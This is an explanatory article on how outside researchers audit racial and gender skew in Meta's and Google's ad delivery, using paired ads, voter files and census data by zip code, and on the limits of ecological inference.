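# Auditing ad delivery from outside with location and census data, and what the method can show about deployed AI systems

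## How an online ad finds its audience and what an outsider can see

Online advertising platforms charge businesses and public bodies to show ads to people who use a website or an app. On the largest platforms, run by Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Google, the advertiser describes the people it wants to reach, and machine learning chooses which of them see the ad. This choice matters most for ads that offer housing, jobs or credit, where US law forbids discrimination by race, sex and other protected traits. Neither company reports the race of the people an ad reached, so researchers testing whether the software favours one racial group have to infer race from data the companies do report, usually location, and public records of who lives where. They run these tests as ordinary paying customers. A test by someone who sees only what any user or customer can put into a system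 and get out of it is called a *black-box audit*.

### From the advertiser's choices to the auction

Suppose a warehouse company wants job applicants and places an ad on Facebook. It writes the text, adds a picture, sets a budget and picks a goal, such as clicks on a link to the application form. It also chooses who may see the ad, which is called *targeting*. It can select people by place, age, gender or interests, or it can upload a list of names, addresses and phone numbers, which Meta matches to accounts and turns into a "Custom Audience". Meta limits these options for job ads. According to its paper *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), advertisers of housing, jobs and credit may not target by gender, by age or by interests that appear to describe a protected group, and any location they choose must cover a radius of at least 15 miles.

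What happens next is *ad delivery*, the platform's choice of who among those targeted actually sees the ad. Each time a person scrolls toward a free advertising slot, Meta's system gathers the ads whose target audience includes that person and runs an auction among them. The ad with the highest "total value" wins the slot. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as:

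**Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The estimated action rate is the probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants, which here is to click the link. Machine-learning models predict it from the person's earlier behaviour, such as which ads they clicked and which apps they installed. Other models produce the quality score from signals such as how often viewers hide the ad and whether its wording is sensational.

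Advertisers usually set a budget and let Meta's software bid for them, person by person, though they can cap each bid. Imana and colleagues therefore treat all three terms, including the bid, as controlled by Meta's machine learning. Instagram's help page for users instead describes the bid as the advertiser's.

In an invented example, the software bids $4 for a click on the warehouse ad, which has a quality score of 0.02. The models predict a 3 percent chance that Ann will click, so the ad's total value for her is 4 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.14. They predict a 1 percent chance for Beth, which gives a total value of 0.06. If the best rival ad has a total value of 0.10 for both women, Ann sees the warehouse ad and Beth sees the rival ad. The warehouse company targeted both women, and its settings did not distinguish between them.

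In practice, platforms may also hold back an ad from someone who has just seen another by the same advertiser, and they may spread a budget over the day. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) describe these mechanisms in *Discrimination through optimization* and add that the platforms do not document them well. An auditor who knows the formula can therefore still be unable to recompute a single auction.

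### Why an ad aimed at everyone can reach one group more

If the models' predictions are higher on average for people like Ann than for people like Beth, and the two groups differ in race or gender, the ad's audience will have a *skew*, meaning that its demographic make-up differs from some stated comparison. Calling this a skew doesn't imply that it is discrimination, which is a separate and partly legal question.

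Predicted relevance is the most direct cause. Ali and colleagues showed that it can affect delivery before viewers react to an ad. They took pictures stereotypically of interest to men or to women and made them more than 98 percent transparent, so that a human viewer saw a blank white square while the image data remained in the file. Facebook still delivered the ads to measurably different audiences. Viewers could not have been reacting to the pictures, so software must have classified the images and steered the ads accordingly.

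Competition can lead two identical ads to reach different audiences. If a cosmetics firm bids enough for Ann's attention to raise the rival ad's total value to 0.18, the warehouse ad loses Ann as well, unless the software raises its bid above $5.33. A small budget may not cover that. Ali and colleagues ran the same ad, targeted at the same audience, with daily budgets between $1 and $50. The ads with the smallest budgets reached an audience that was more than 55 percent male, while the one with the largest budget reached an audience that was less than 45 percent male. They were testing a conjecture by two marketing researchers, Lambrecht and Tucker, that women cost more to reach. Lambrecht and Tucker's own ads for careers in science and engineering had gone mostly to men, even though women clicked on them at higher rates. An employer with a small budget can therefore reach a mostly male audience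 even if no person or model has predicted that women would not want the job.

People also differ in how they use a platform. Someone who scrolls for two hours a day takes part in many more auctions than someone who looks in once a week, and some groups click on a given kind of ad more than others do. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists these differing rates of engagement, along with relevance and competition, as core causes of skew. Where groups do click at different rates, even a perfectly accurate model would produce a skewed audience, so better prediction alone will not remove the skew. Meta concedes much the same point with its example of women who have had fewer role models in physics, express less interest in physics careers and so might see fewer ads for them.

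This also happens outside experiments and on platforms other than Facebook. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search in 2024. The agency wanted an audience that was half male and half female, like the state's population, but its campaigns consistently skewed toward users Google had labelled male.

Several causes shape an ad's audience at once, so auditors can tell little from a single ad about which cause made its audience lopsided. They therefore run *paired ads*, two ads with the same budget, timing and target audience. For housing, job and credit ads, Meta has added a corrective called the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts bids while an ad is running.

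### What comes back to the advertiser

Once the ad is running, the advertiser can see figures such as *impressions*, the number of times the ad appeared on a screen, and *reach*, the number of different people who saw it. An ad shown 1,000 times to 400 people has 1,000 impressions and a reach of 400. The difference matters because a platform could even out impressions between two groups by repeatedly showing the ad to the same few members of one group.

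The advertiser also sees clicks and total spending, and can ask for the results by group. The list in Meta's *Insights API Breakdowns*, the company's documentation for software that fetches these figures, runs to dozens of entries, most of them about devices and formats. The ones that describe people are age, gender and location. Race is not there. Nor are the names of the people reached, the bids, or the price paid for any one viewer. Google's position is similar, with a little more on the personal side and a good deal more on the map:

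| | Meta | Google Ads |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | Yes | Yes, with an "Unknown" group |
| Other personal traits | None | Household income, parental status |
| Race | No | No |
| Smallest US area of use to an auditor | Media market | Postal code |
| What "location" refers to | Hometown, current city and usual whereabouts | Physical location, or a place the person showed interest in |

Some of Google's demographic labels are guesses. Google's *About demographic targeting* says the company uses account settings when a person is signed in and otherwise may estimate from their browsing. For example, it may put someone who visits gardening sites with mostly female readers in the "female" category. Meta takes gender from what users enter in their profiles.

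Google's *About measuring geographic performance* confirms that an advertiser targeting the United States can see results by postal code, but the location in the report is the one Google used to match the ad. A person in Chicago searching for flats in Atlanta may appear under Atlanta. Some impressions have no location finer than the country, so the postal codes may not add up to the campaign's total. An auditor who combines such a report with population data will therefore match some viewers to neighbourhoods where they do not live.

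Meta's location data have the opposite problem. They tend to reflect where a person lives or usually is, which suits a comparison with residents, but the areas are very large. For years, the unit below the state was the *designated market area* (DMA). Nielsen drew 210 of these areas, each usually made up of many counties, to measure local television audiences. Opoosun (2026), in *Transitioning to Comscore Markets for automotive model ads*, announced for Meta that a rival product, Comscore Markets, would replace Nielsen's areas in all of Meta's targeting and reporting on June 22, 2026. NinjaCat's *Meta Ads* (2026), a notice to customers of its reporting software, confirms that the DMA breakdown no longer returns data.

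The change is a manageable problem for auditors. Social Media Today reports that Comscore's map also has 210 areas drawn around local television markets, and Meta supplies a table for converting the old codes to the new. But some boundaries may differ, so a person who lives near one may now be in a different market, and anyone repeating an older audit has to check which counties each market now contains. The new breakdown is also off by default and provides data only from the time the advertiser switches it on, so an auditor who forgets to do this before launching the ads may lose the result. Even Meta's bulk export for statistical modelling, described in its *Marketing Mix Modeling Breakdown on Insights API*, gives impressions and spending by country, region and market, but not by zip code.

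Meta lets advertisers break down results by age and gender together, but not by region combined with either, so an auditor who infers race from location cannot directly request separate figures for Black women and white women. Meta also warned in its documentation for the DMA breakdown that it estimated reach from a sample, so figures for areas with few viewers could be wrong or missing. It advised advertisers to fetch impressions as well.

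### Places and the people who live in them

Location can be used to estimate race only when it is combined with a count of residents, which in the United States comes from the Census Bureau. Zip codes are the obvious way to link the two, though the postal service assigns them to delivery routes rather than areas. A route is a string of streets or sometimes a single large building. For mapping, the Bureau builds *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas* (ZCTAs) out of census blocks, the smallest areas on its map. According to the Bureau's *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs)*, each block with housing is assigned to the zip code that most of its addresses use. Every inhabited place falls within a ZCTA, but not every zip code has one, and households near an edge can be counted in a neighbouring ZCTA.

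The U.S. Census Bureau publishes tables of ZCTA residents by race and by Hispanic origin, which it treats as separate questions. Many of these tables come from the American Community Survey, a continuing sample survey, so their figures have margins of error. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reproduces one such table for ZCTA 11201 in Brooklyn. It puts the population at 69,755 and the number of Black residents at 8,399 (12 percent), plus or minus 1,017, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 7,400 to 9,400. Most ZCTAs are far smaller than this one, and the Bureau issues single-year survey estimates only for places with at least 65,000 people. An auditor will therefore normally use figures pooled over five years, which can be out of date for a fast-changing neighbourhood.

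A deeper problem is that the census counts everyone who lives in the area, including people without a Facebook account and users the auction did not select to see the ad. If 12 percent of residents are Black, the Black share of the ad's viewers there could still be higher or lower.

### From names to viewers

In 2013 the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney conducted the first well-known outside audit of ad delivery, using names rather than maps. She studied the ads that Google's AdSense service placed beside searches for people's names. A search for "Trevon Jones" might bring up a neutral ad for public records or one asking whether Trevon Jones had been arrested. Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, searched 2,184 names on two websites, using first names given more often to Black or to white babies. Black-identifying names drew arrest ads more often, and the difference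 was statistically significant. Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement* reports that these names were 25 percent more likely to draw an arrest ad from the background-check firm Instant Checkmate.

Sweeney showed the pattern but could not determine its cause. In answers to readers' questions, preserved in the AI Incident Database, she asked whether the advertiser had supplied more arrest ads for Black names, whether the public had clicked on them more often, or whether Google's way of storing ads for quick delivery had contributed. Google and Instant Checkmate denied racial profiling.

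Attention then shifted for some years to targeting, especially after ProPublica journalists showed in 2016 that they could buy Facebook housing ads that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". When the US housing department later sued, Facebook replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. Ali and colleagues looked for such evidence by running hundreds of ads for a little over $8,500. Sweeney had studied race through the names she chose to search for, but Ali and colleagues needed to know the race of the people who saw their ads, which was harder to determine because they never saw those people.

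Auditors have since inferred viewers' race in three ways. The simplest is to assume that an ad's viewers in each area had the same racial make-up as the area's residents in the census. Ali and colleagues instead used a *voter file*, a state's public list of registered voters, to build an audience of Black voters from some media markets and white voters from others, so that the market in Facebook's report indicated the viewer's race. Where the voter file does not record race, an auditor can estimate it from each person's surname and place of residence, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), and build the audience from those estimates.

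## Choosing the comparison that would show skew

Suppose an auditor runs the warehouse ad and estimates that 60 percent of the people it reached were Black and 40 percent white. That figure doesn't yet show a skew. It could be high for the area, low for the people who might have seen the ad, or about what any other ad would have produced. The auditor needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the verdict, as these invented figures show:

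| Baseline | Black share of the baseline | Verdict on an audience that is 60 percent Black |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of the targeted area, from the census | 45 percent | Skewed toward Black people by 15 points |
| Facebook users who live there | 52 percent | Skewed toward Black people by 8 points |
| Eligible audience | 60 percent | No skew |
| Audience of a second ad, for delivery drivers, run alongside | 75 percent | Skewed away from Black people by 15 points |

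### What each baseline measures

The census is the easiest baseline to obtain, and it suits an advertiser with a duty to a whole population. The state agency that Corpus and Koenecke worked with wanted its audience to match the state's residents, regardless of what caused any mismatch. The census is a poor baseline for investigating the platform, because a gap may only mean that Black residents are more likely than white residents to have Facebook accounts.

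Using the platform's users as the baseline removes that problem, but the result depends on who counts as a user. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, reported that women made up 59 percent of Facebook's active users worldwide but held 44 percent of its profiles. An audience that was half female would therefore be skewed toward men compared with active users, but toward women compared with profiles. Facebook doesn't publish either count by race.

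The *eligible audience* is narrower, consisting only of platform users who fit an ad's targeting and have recently seen ads of any kind. Only Meta can count these users. It adopted this baseline in 2022 for the system it was building to correct the delivery of housing ads. In *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness*, Austin (2022) wrote for the company that the age, gender and estimated race of an ad's audience should match those of the people eligible to see it.

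An outsider can partly control the racial makeup of the eligible audience by uploading a list of people whose race is known, half Black and half white. The eligible audience may still not be evenly split, because Facebook will not find an account for everyone on the list and some account holders rarely log in. When Ali and colleagues uploaded lists of a million random phone numbers, Facebook matched only about 220,000 on each. It gave no count for their lists of voters, which included names and addresses. Unequal activity and prices can have a large effect. In an experiment in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues, 2022), people aged 45 or over made up 58 percent of the uploaded list and more than 70 percent of the audience.

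Comparing the ad with a second one makes these counts unnecessary. If two ads draw on the same pool of people, the make-up of the pool can't explain a difference between their audiences. But the result is only relative. The 15-point gap in the table could mean that Meta's software steered the warehouse ad away from Black users, or that it steered the driver ad toward them. If it had steered both ads away from Black users equally, the pair would show no skew.

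### Why one ad was not enough

Lambrecht and Tucker's study shows that explaining the audience of even a single ad takes a lot of work and still leaves doubt. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), which ran the same Facebook ad in 191 countries. The ad was aimed at all adults and had a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers". The site offered at most $0.20 per click, but raised this limit to as much as $0.60 in 29 countries where the ad was reaching too few people.

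Facebook showed the ad about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. Among people aged 35 to 44, men received 45 percent more impressions than women.

Lambrecht and Tucker considered several explanations for why the ad reached fewer women than men. Women clicked on 0.167 percent of impressions and men on 0.131 percent, so a lower click rate among women cannot explain why software that optimizes for clicks would show them the ad less often. Facebook also seemed to have enough suitable women, since its planning tool estimated that an ad aimed at Americans interested in science or engineering could reach 33 million women and 26 million men. The gap in the number of people reached had no significant relation to World Bank measures of women's schooling, employment or legal equality in each country, as it might have if the software had picked up local prejudice from earlier data.

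The remaining explanation was price. Facebook suggested bids to advertisers for each age group and gender. These averaged 45 cents overall and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, with the largest premiums between the ages of 25 and 44. The website paid about 12 cents for a click from either gender, but this is compatible with higher prices for women because its maximum bid was also the same for both. It could have lost the more expensive auctions for women and paid ordinary prices in those it won. Data from a separate online retailer suggested why other firms might bid more for women, who were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts after clicking on its ads.

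Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive", because they could not observe the auctions. Their click rates are also limited to the women Facebook chose to show the ad to, who may have been more interested in STEM careers than the women it did not choose.

When they repeated the test on Instagram, the explanations became harder to separate. Women received 1,560 of the 11,155 impressions. They clicked on 0.27 percent of them, compared with 0.59 percent for men, and each click cost $1.74, compared with $0.95 for men. From a single ad, an auditor can't tell whether the software showed the ad to women less often because it predicted fewer clicks from them, because their clicks cost more, or for both reasons.

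### How a pair cancels the other explanations

The remedy is to run paired ads and compare their audiences with each other. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, call this the only known way to isolate the delivery algorithm's role. They add that audits without this control, including those by Sweeney and by Lambrecht and Tucker, did not give regulators enough to bring a discrimination claim against a platform.

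A simplified calculation shows why it works. Take the odds that a viewer is Black, meaning the number of Black viewers divided by the number of white viewers. An audience that is 60 percent Black has odds of 60/40, or 1.5. Suppose that three things multiply together to produce the odds:

**Odds for an ad = odds in the eligible audience × price factor × prediction factor**

In the invented case, the eligible audience is 60 percent Black, so its odds are 1.5. Suppose that rival advertisers bid more for the Black users in this area, so that any ad wins their attention only 0.8 times as often as it wins white users' attention. Suppose also that Meta's models predict more interest in the warehouse job among Black users, which multiplies the odds by 1.25. For the driver job, the models predict a larger difference, and the factor is 2.5. Then:

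- Warehouse ad: 1.5 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.5, or 60 percent Black
- Driver ad: 1.5 × 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.0, or 75 percent Black

Dividing the driver ad's odds by the warehouse ad's gives 2, which is also 2.5 divided by 1.25. The make-up of the eligible audience and the price factor cancel out, so the auditor doesn't need to know them. The calculation also shows that the warehouse ad matched the eligible-audience baseline only because prices and predictions offset each other, which the comparison with that baseline had hidden.

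In a real auction, the platform multiplies the bid by the predicted action rate, so the effects of price and prediction are harder to separate. How much a higher prediction changes an ad's audience depends on how close together the rival ads score in the auction. An auditor can therefore attribute a difference between the two audiences to how the platform handled the two ads, but can't infer the models' predictions from the size of that difference.

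For the other factors to cancel, the ads have to run under the same conditions. Kaplan and colleagues launched theirs at the same moment, from the same account, with the same daily budget and goal, and stopped them after exactly 24 hours. If more women than men are online at noon, that imbalance affects both ads. If a cosmetics firm starts bidding heavily for young women, it outbids both ads. Two ads with the same target audience also bid against each other, which could distort the result. Ali and colleagues ran some experiments both on separate random audiences and on all US users, found equivalent skews, and concluded that this competition mattered little.

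Comparing a pair of ads does not remove the effect of real differences between what they advertise. If more Black than white users in the area want driving work or hold the necessary licence, and the models predict this correctly, the pair will still show a skew. Calling that skew discrimination is harder to justify if the auditor cannot rule out differences in qualification.

The page an ad links to can also affect delivery. Ali and colleagues ran two ads with no headline, no text and a blank picture, one linked to bodybuilding.com and the other to the women's magazine site elle.com. The first ad's audience was 48 percent male and the second's was 40 percent male. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of a photograph should therefore link both ads to the same page. An auditor comparing two employers can't do this and has to accept that the landing pages will differ too.

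Recent changes at Meta have made it harder to hold everything else fixed. Hutchinson (2026) reported in August, in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements*, that advertisers are losing the power to choose which of Meta's apps carry their ads. If the software puts one ad mostly on Instagram and the other mostly on Facebook, their audiences may differ for that reason. Meta would still have made the choice, so the skew would still come from delivery, but the auditor could not prevent it by confining both ads to one app. Meta's AI also edits ads, and Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, reports that new terms make advertisers solely responsible for the edits. An auditor who has changed only the face in a picture now has to check that Meta has changed nothing else.

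### Varying the budget, the wording and the picture

Ali and colleagues used the design to test one feature of an ad at a time. In one experiment they changed only the daily budget, and the share of men who saw the ad fell as the budget rose from $1 to $50. Among all US users, the correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88, close to a straight-line fall. They therefore used equal budgets within each later experiment, usually $20 a day.

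They then compared an ad about bodybuilding with one about cosmetics. They started with bare links, then added the text, headline and picture in turn. The text and headline made little difference. Once the pictures were added, the bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75 percent male, and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90 percent female.

Ali and colleagues tested whether the skew arose because men and women had responded differently to the pictures and the software had adjusted to their clicks. They let both ads run for about six and a half hours, then swapped the pictures. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, while men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly. Together with the results from the nearly invisible pictures described earlier, this is strong evidence that Facebook's software was reacting to the image itself.

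The ads with invisible pictures also showed that the software can skew delivery more when the target audience is larger. When Ali and colleagues aimed these ads at a few hundred thousand people matched from random phone numbers, the audience was 43 percent men for the "masculine" pictures and 39 percent for the "feminine" ones. When they aimed them at all US users, the figures were roughly 60 and 45 percent.

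The audience used to measure race came from voter files and contained nearly equal numbers of Black and white voters from North Carolina. An ad for the year's top 30 albums reached an audience that was 45 percent white, compared with 80 percent for an ad for country albums and 13 percent for an ad for hip-hop albums. Few people would object to these differences, which may reflect accurate predictions of musical taste by the software.

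The job ads were more troubling. Ali and colleagues advertised eleven occupations, each with five pictures: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and a scene without people. All the ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy. Together, the five lumber ads reached an audience more than 90 percent male and more than 70 percent white, while the five janitor ads reached one more than 65 percent female and more than 75 percent Black. In the most extreme cases, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 percent female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75 percent Black. Most differences between pairs of occupations remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

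Each occupation had its own text, pictures and page of real vacancies, so the experiment couldn't identify which of these had affected who saw the ads. It also covered only ads that Ali and colleagues had written. They say that other people's lumberjack ads might reach a different audience, though they think similar skews are likely.

Their housing ads offered property to rent or to buy and made it look cheap or luxurious. They also ran a generic ad that linked to Google. The results show how the choice of baseline changes the verdict. Ads for luxury rentals reached an audience that was about 73 percent Black, and ads for cheap houses to buy reached one that was about 51 percent Black. Compared with the evenly divided voter list, the luxury rentals look skewed and the cheap houses look fair. But the generic ad's audience was also roughly 72 percent Black, presumably because of who was online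 and what rival advertisers were paying. Compared with that ad, the luxury rentals had no noticeable skew, and the cheap houses had a large skew toward white users.

### Varying the person in the picture

Ali and colleagues' job ads did not show whether the race of the person pictured affected delivery. Kaplan and colleagues isolated that effect by keeping the rest of the ad constant. They took the text of an advertisement for a university's professional master's programme, removed the university's name and linked every ad to the same guide to careers in project management. They bought 100 stock photographs, five for each combination of two races, two genders and five age groups from child to elderly. They ran each photograph twice, reversing the link between the audience's race and state in the second run to cancel regional differences. The 200 ads cost $388 and reached about 24,000 people.

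When the picture showed a Black person, 73.8 percent of the audience was Black, compared with 56.3 percent when it showed a white person. The 17.5-point gap is evidence of steering. Either figure alone would be weak evidence, because the audience was unlikely to divide evenly even with a balanced target list. A linear regression that held the other traits constant estimated that picturing a Black person raised the Black share of the audience by 18 points. Pictures of women, however, did not reach more women overall, partly because Facebook showed pictures of younger women disproportionately to men over 55. Pictures of children did go more to women.

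Stock photographs also differ in lighting, clothing and expression, any of which an image classifier might detect. Kaplan and colleagues therefore generated faces with StyleGAN 2, a neural network that produces realistic portraits of people who do not exist. They began with five faces and altered the apparent age, race and gender of each, leaving the background and pose nearly unchanged. In this experiment, which was limited to users under 45, picturing a Black person raised the Black share of the audience by 23 percentage points. The effect was 25 points in a later run with the stock photographs and almost the same age limit, so incidental features of the photographs can't explain most of the racial difference. The control worked less well for gender, because making a face look female also tended to broaden its smile.

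They then placed adult faces on backgrounds suited to the same eleven occupations. An ad for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 55 percent Black when it showed a Black man and 28 percent Black when it showed a white man. The audience shifted in the same direction for most of the other occupations, by varying amounts. They found no consistent effect for gender.

An employer that put a Black worker in its recruitment picture to attract more diverse applicants may therefore have changed who saw the ad as well as how people responded to it. If it used only pictures of white workers, Black users were less likely to see the ad. The occupation also affected who saw the ad, and could work in the opposite direction from the picture.

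### Varying the tool that builds the audience

Auditors can also run the same ad twice and change how the platform selects the target audience. Facebook's *Lookalike Audiences* tool took a list of people from an advertiser, such as existing customers, and found other users who resembled them. After the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in 2018, Facebook agreed to provide a modified version, *Special Ad Audiences*, for housing, job and credit ads. It did not use age, gender, zip code, interests or several other traits when looking for similar people. For a time advertisers could use both tools, so outsiders could test whether removing those inputs had removed the skew.

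In *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) built seven lists of 10,000 New York voters, ranging from all women to all men. They gave each list to both tools and ran the same ad for Google's search engine to the resulting audiences. They chose a neutral ad because Facebook automatically recognised housing, job and credit ads, and they could not have used the Lookalike tool for those.

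When the source list was all women, viewers were 96.1 percent women with the Lookalike Audience and 91.2 percent women with the Special Ad Audience. When the list was all men, viewers were more than 95 percent men with both. The Special Ad Audience tool had no access to gender, but the traits it could still use were enough to reproduce most of the imbalance. Comparing the two tools was necessary because even with a half-and-half list, the Lookalike Audience's viewers were about 70 percent men. Prices or ad delivery may have caused that shift, which would have affected both tools.

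Measuring race did not require running any ads. Facebook's purchasing page estimated how many people in an audience an advertiser could reach each day, and advertisers could exclude one list from another. In the worked example, a Lookalike Audience had an estimated daily reach of 397,000, which fell to 360,000 after a reference list of white voters was excluded. The 37,000 people removed were about 46 percent of the 81,000 whom Facebook could reach from the reference list alone.

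Using this method, Sapiezynski and colleagues found that a Special Ad Audience built from Black voters contained 62.3 percent of the reachable Black voters on their reference list and 12.3 percent of the white voters. For the ordinary Lookalike Audience, the figures were 61.0 and 16.0 percent, so the Special Ad Audience did not narrow the racial gap. But these percentages cover only voters in North Carolina. Each tool selected about 2.3 million people from across the country, and the race of most of them was unknown.

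To test what this might mean for an employer, the researchers acted as if they were Facebook recruiting staff. They generated 12 million possible company email addresses, 11,000 of which matched real accounts, and requested a Special Ad Audience of similar people. When they showed a generic job ad to that audience, 88 percent of the people it reached were men, compared with 54 percent for the same kind of ad shown to an audience built from random phone numbers. An employer relying on the tool to find people like its current staff without copying their gender balance would have been badly misled, although a test based on one company's workforce can't show how common the problem was.

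Delivery then added its own skew. Within a single Special Ad Audience built from random users, men made up 66 percent of the people who saw an ad for artificial intelligence jobs and 28 percent of those who saw an ad for supermarket jobs. Reforming the tool that selected the audience had not changed how the delivery system chose who in that audience saw each ad.

### What Meta has changed since

No one can repeat the comparison of the two tools for these ads today. Meta announced in June 2022 that it would withdraw Special Ad Audiences for housing, jobs and credit. According to the Justice Department, Meta's settlement with the US government required this only for housing ads, by the end of that year. In January 2023, Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* confirmed that the tool was gone and that the Variance Reduction System was in use for US housing ads. Meta extended the system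 to job and credit ads later that year.

The Facebook job and housing results above therefore predate this corrective. Ali and colleagues published theirs in 2019, and Kaplan and colleagues ran their ads between March and May 2022. A pair of job ads bought now would show the skew that remains after Meta has adjusted the delivery of both toward their eligible audience.

The paired design still works, since an advertiser can still choose a budget, a picture and a landing page. The limits on targeting may even have made it more useful. Ali and colleagues warned that advertisers with fewer ways to narrow an audience would rely on larger ones, leaving more of the selection to the platform. Also, according to *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), Meta applies the corrective only to ads that advertisers themselves identify as offering housing, jobs or credit,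 which would not include the cosmetics, bodybuilding or music ads.

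## Estimating race from zip codes and census tables alone

Even with a well-matched pair of ads, the auditor still needs to know the race of the people who saw them. The simplest way to estimate this is to combine the platform's count of viewers in each area with the Census Bureau's count of residents by race. This requires only an advertising account and a spreadsheet, with no list of names to upload. The weakness is that these counts do not show which residents saw the ads.

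### One report, several possible audiences

Suppose the warehouse ad runs in two invented zip codes, Northside and Lakeview, each with 10,000 residents. Northside is 80 percent Black and Lakeview is 10 percent Black, and everyone else in both is white. The platform reports that the ad reached 112 people in Northside and 84 in Lakeview. The auditor multiplies each count by the Black share of residents:

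- Northside: 112 × 0.80 = 89.6 Black viewers
- Lakeview: 84 × 0.10 = 8.4 Black viewers

That makes 98 Black viewers out of 196, or 50 percent. Black people are 9,000 of the 20,000 residents, or 45 percent, so the ad appears to skew 5 percentage points toward Black people. This calculation can be called *census weighting*.

Multiplying 112 by 0.80 is correct only if the ad reached Northside's Black and white residents at the same rate. An auditor who suspects the software of treating racial groups differently has therefore assumed that it does not do so within any zip code. Other assumptions fit the report just as well:

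| How the ad reached people | Northside viewers (Black / white) | Lakeview viewers (Black / white) | Black share of audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| By race only: 1.2% of Black and 0.8% of white residents in both places | 96 / 16 | 12 / 72 | 55.1% |
| By place only: 1.12% of everyone in Northside, 0.84% of everyone in Lakeview | 89.6 / 22.4 | 8.4 / 75.6 | 50.0% |
| By both: more in Northside, but white residents more often than Black residents in each place | 80 / 32 | 6 / 78 | 43.9% |

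Every row adds up to 112 viewers in Northside and 84 in Lakeview, so the platform's report is identical in all three cases. Census weighting therefore always estimates that the audience is 50.0 percent Black. That estimate is correct if delivery depends only on place, but it misses half the skew if delivery depends only on race. In the last row it gets the direction of the skew wrong, because the actual audience is 43.9 percent Black, which is a slight skew toward white people.

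### Scholarship ads in New York

Chang, Bui and McIlwain (2021), in *Targeted Ads and/as Racial Discrimination*, used a rougher version of this method to study Google searches for "college scholarships" in New York City. They had no advertiser's report, so they used data from SEMrush, a marketing firm that estimates each website's visibility and traffic for a given search term in a given zip code. For each website, they took the 20 zip codes, out of 202, where it was most visible. They added up the white, Black and Asian residents of those 20 and compared the result with the whole city.

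Three college websites stood out. The last row of this table rescales Chang and colleagues' figures for the city so that the three groups add up to 100 percent. The rescaled figures are not from their paper.

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| landmark.edu | 71% | 6% | 21% |
| cuny.edu (City University of New York) | 37% | 42% | 19% |
| hope.edu | 50% | 14% | 33% |
| New York City, as published | 45% | 19% | 12% |
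| New York City, rescaled | 59% | 25% | 16% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that Black audiences saw CUNY's ads at more than twice the expected rate. But the shares for each college add up to 97 or 98 percent, while the city's add up to only 76 percent, apparently because the city's total includes people outside the three groups. Rescaling the city's shares changes the size of the differences but does not eliminate them. The Black share for CUNY becomes about 1.7 times the city's, and the Asian share for hope.edu falls from almost three times the city's to about twice. Landmark's shortfall in Black neighbourhoods grows slightly.

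These differences are harder to interpret. The calculation counts all the residents of a website's best 20 zip codes, whether or not they ever searched for a scholarship, so "42 percent Black" describes the neighbourhoods rather than the viewers. The lists of leading websites include Pinterest, Fox News and the Phoenix public library, which suggests that some sites appeared as ordinary search results rather than as ads. Chang and colleagues also picked the three colleges because they diverged most from the city average, and the most extreme of many websites will look unusual partly by chance.

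The study had no paired ad, so it cannot separate a college's choice of where to bid from Google's choice of whom to show the ad to. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that budgets or neighbourhood income might explain the pattern, and they planned to test for income and education later. For the search term "covid-19", the same websites appeared with the same strength in every zip code, so the method does not always produce differences. The study is reasonable evidence that websites offering scholarships were more visible in some kinds of neighbourhood than in others, but not that Black and white New Yorkers living on the same street saw different ads.

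### The ecological fallacy

Drawing conclusions about individuals from data on areas or groups is called *ecological inference*, and drawing the wrong ones is the *ecological fallacy*. The sociologist Robinson gave the classic demonstration in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). The 1930 census recorded both race and illiteracy for individuals, so he could compare the true relationship between them with the one an analyst would have guessed from area totals.

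Among people aged ten and over, about 16 percent of Black Americans and just under 3 percent of white Americans were illiterate. Most people in both groups could read, so the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was weak, at 0.203 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Robinson then correlated the percentage of each state's population that was Black with the percentage that was illiterate, and got 0.773. The correlation rose to 0.946 when he used nine large regions instead of 48 states.

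The correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate even changed sign when it was calculated across states or regions instead of individuals. Among individuals it was 0.118, with about 10 percent of foreign-born people illiterate, compared with 3 percent of those born in the United States. It was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across regions, because immigrants had tended to settle in places where the native-born population was unusually literate. Someone with only the state totals would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives.

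Robinson's explanation also applies to ads. The auditor knows that Northside has 8,000 Black and 2,000 white residents, and that the ad reached 112 people and missed 9,888. These are the row and column totals of a two-by-two table. The racial difference depends on the four counts inside the table, and many different sets of counts add up to the same totals.

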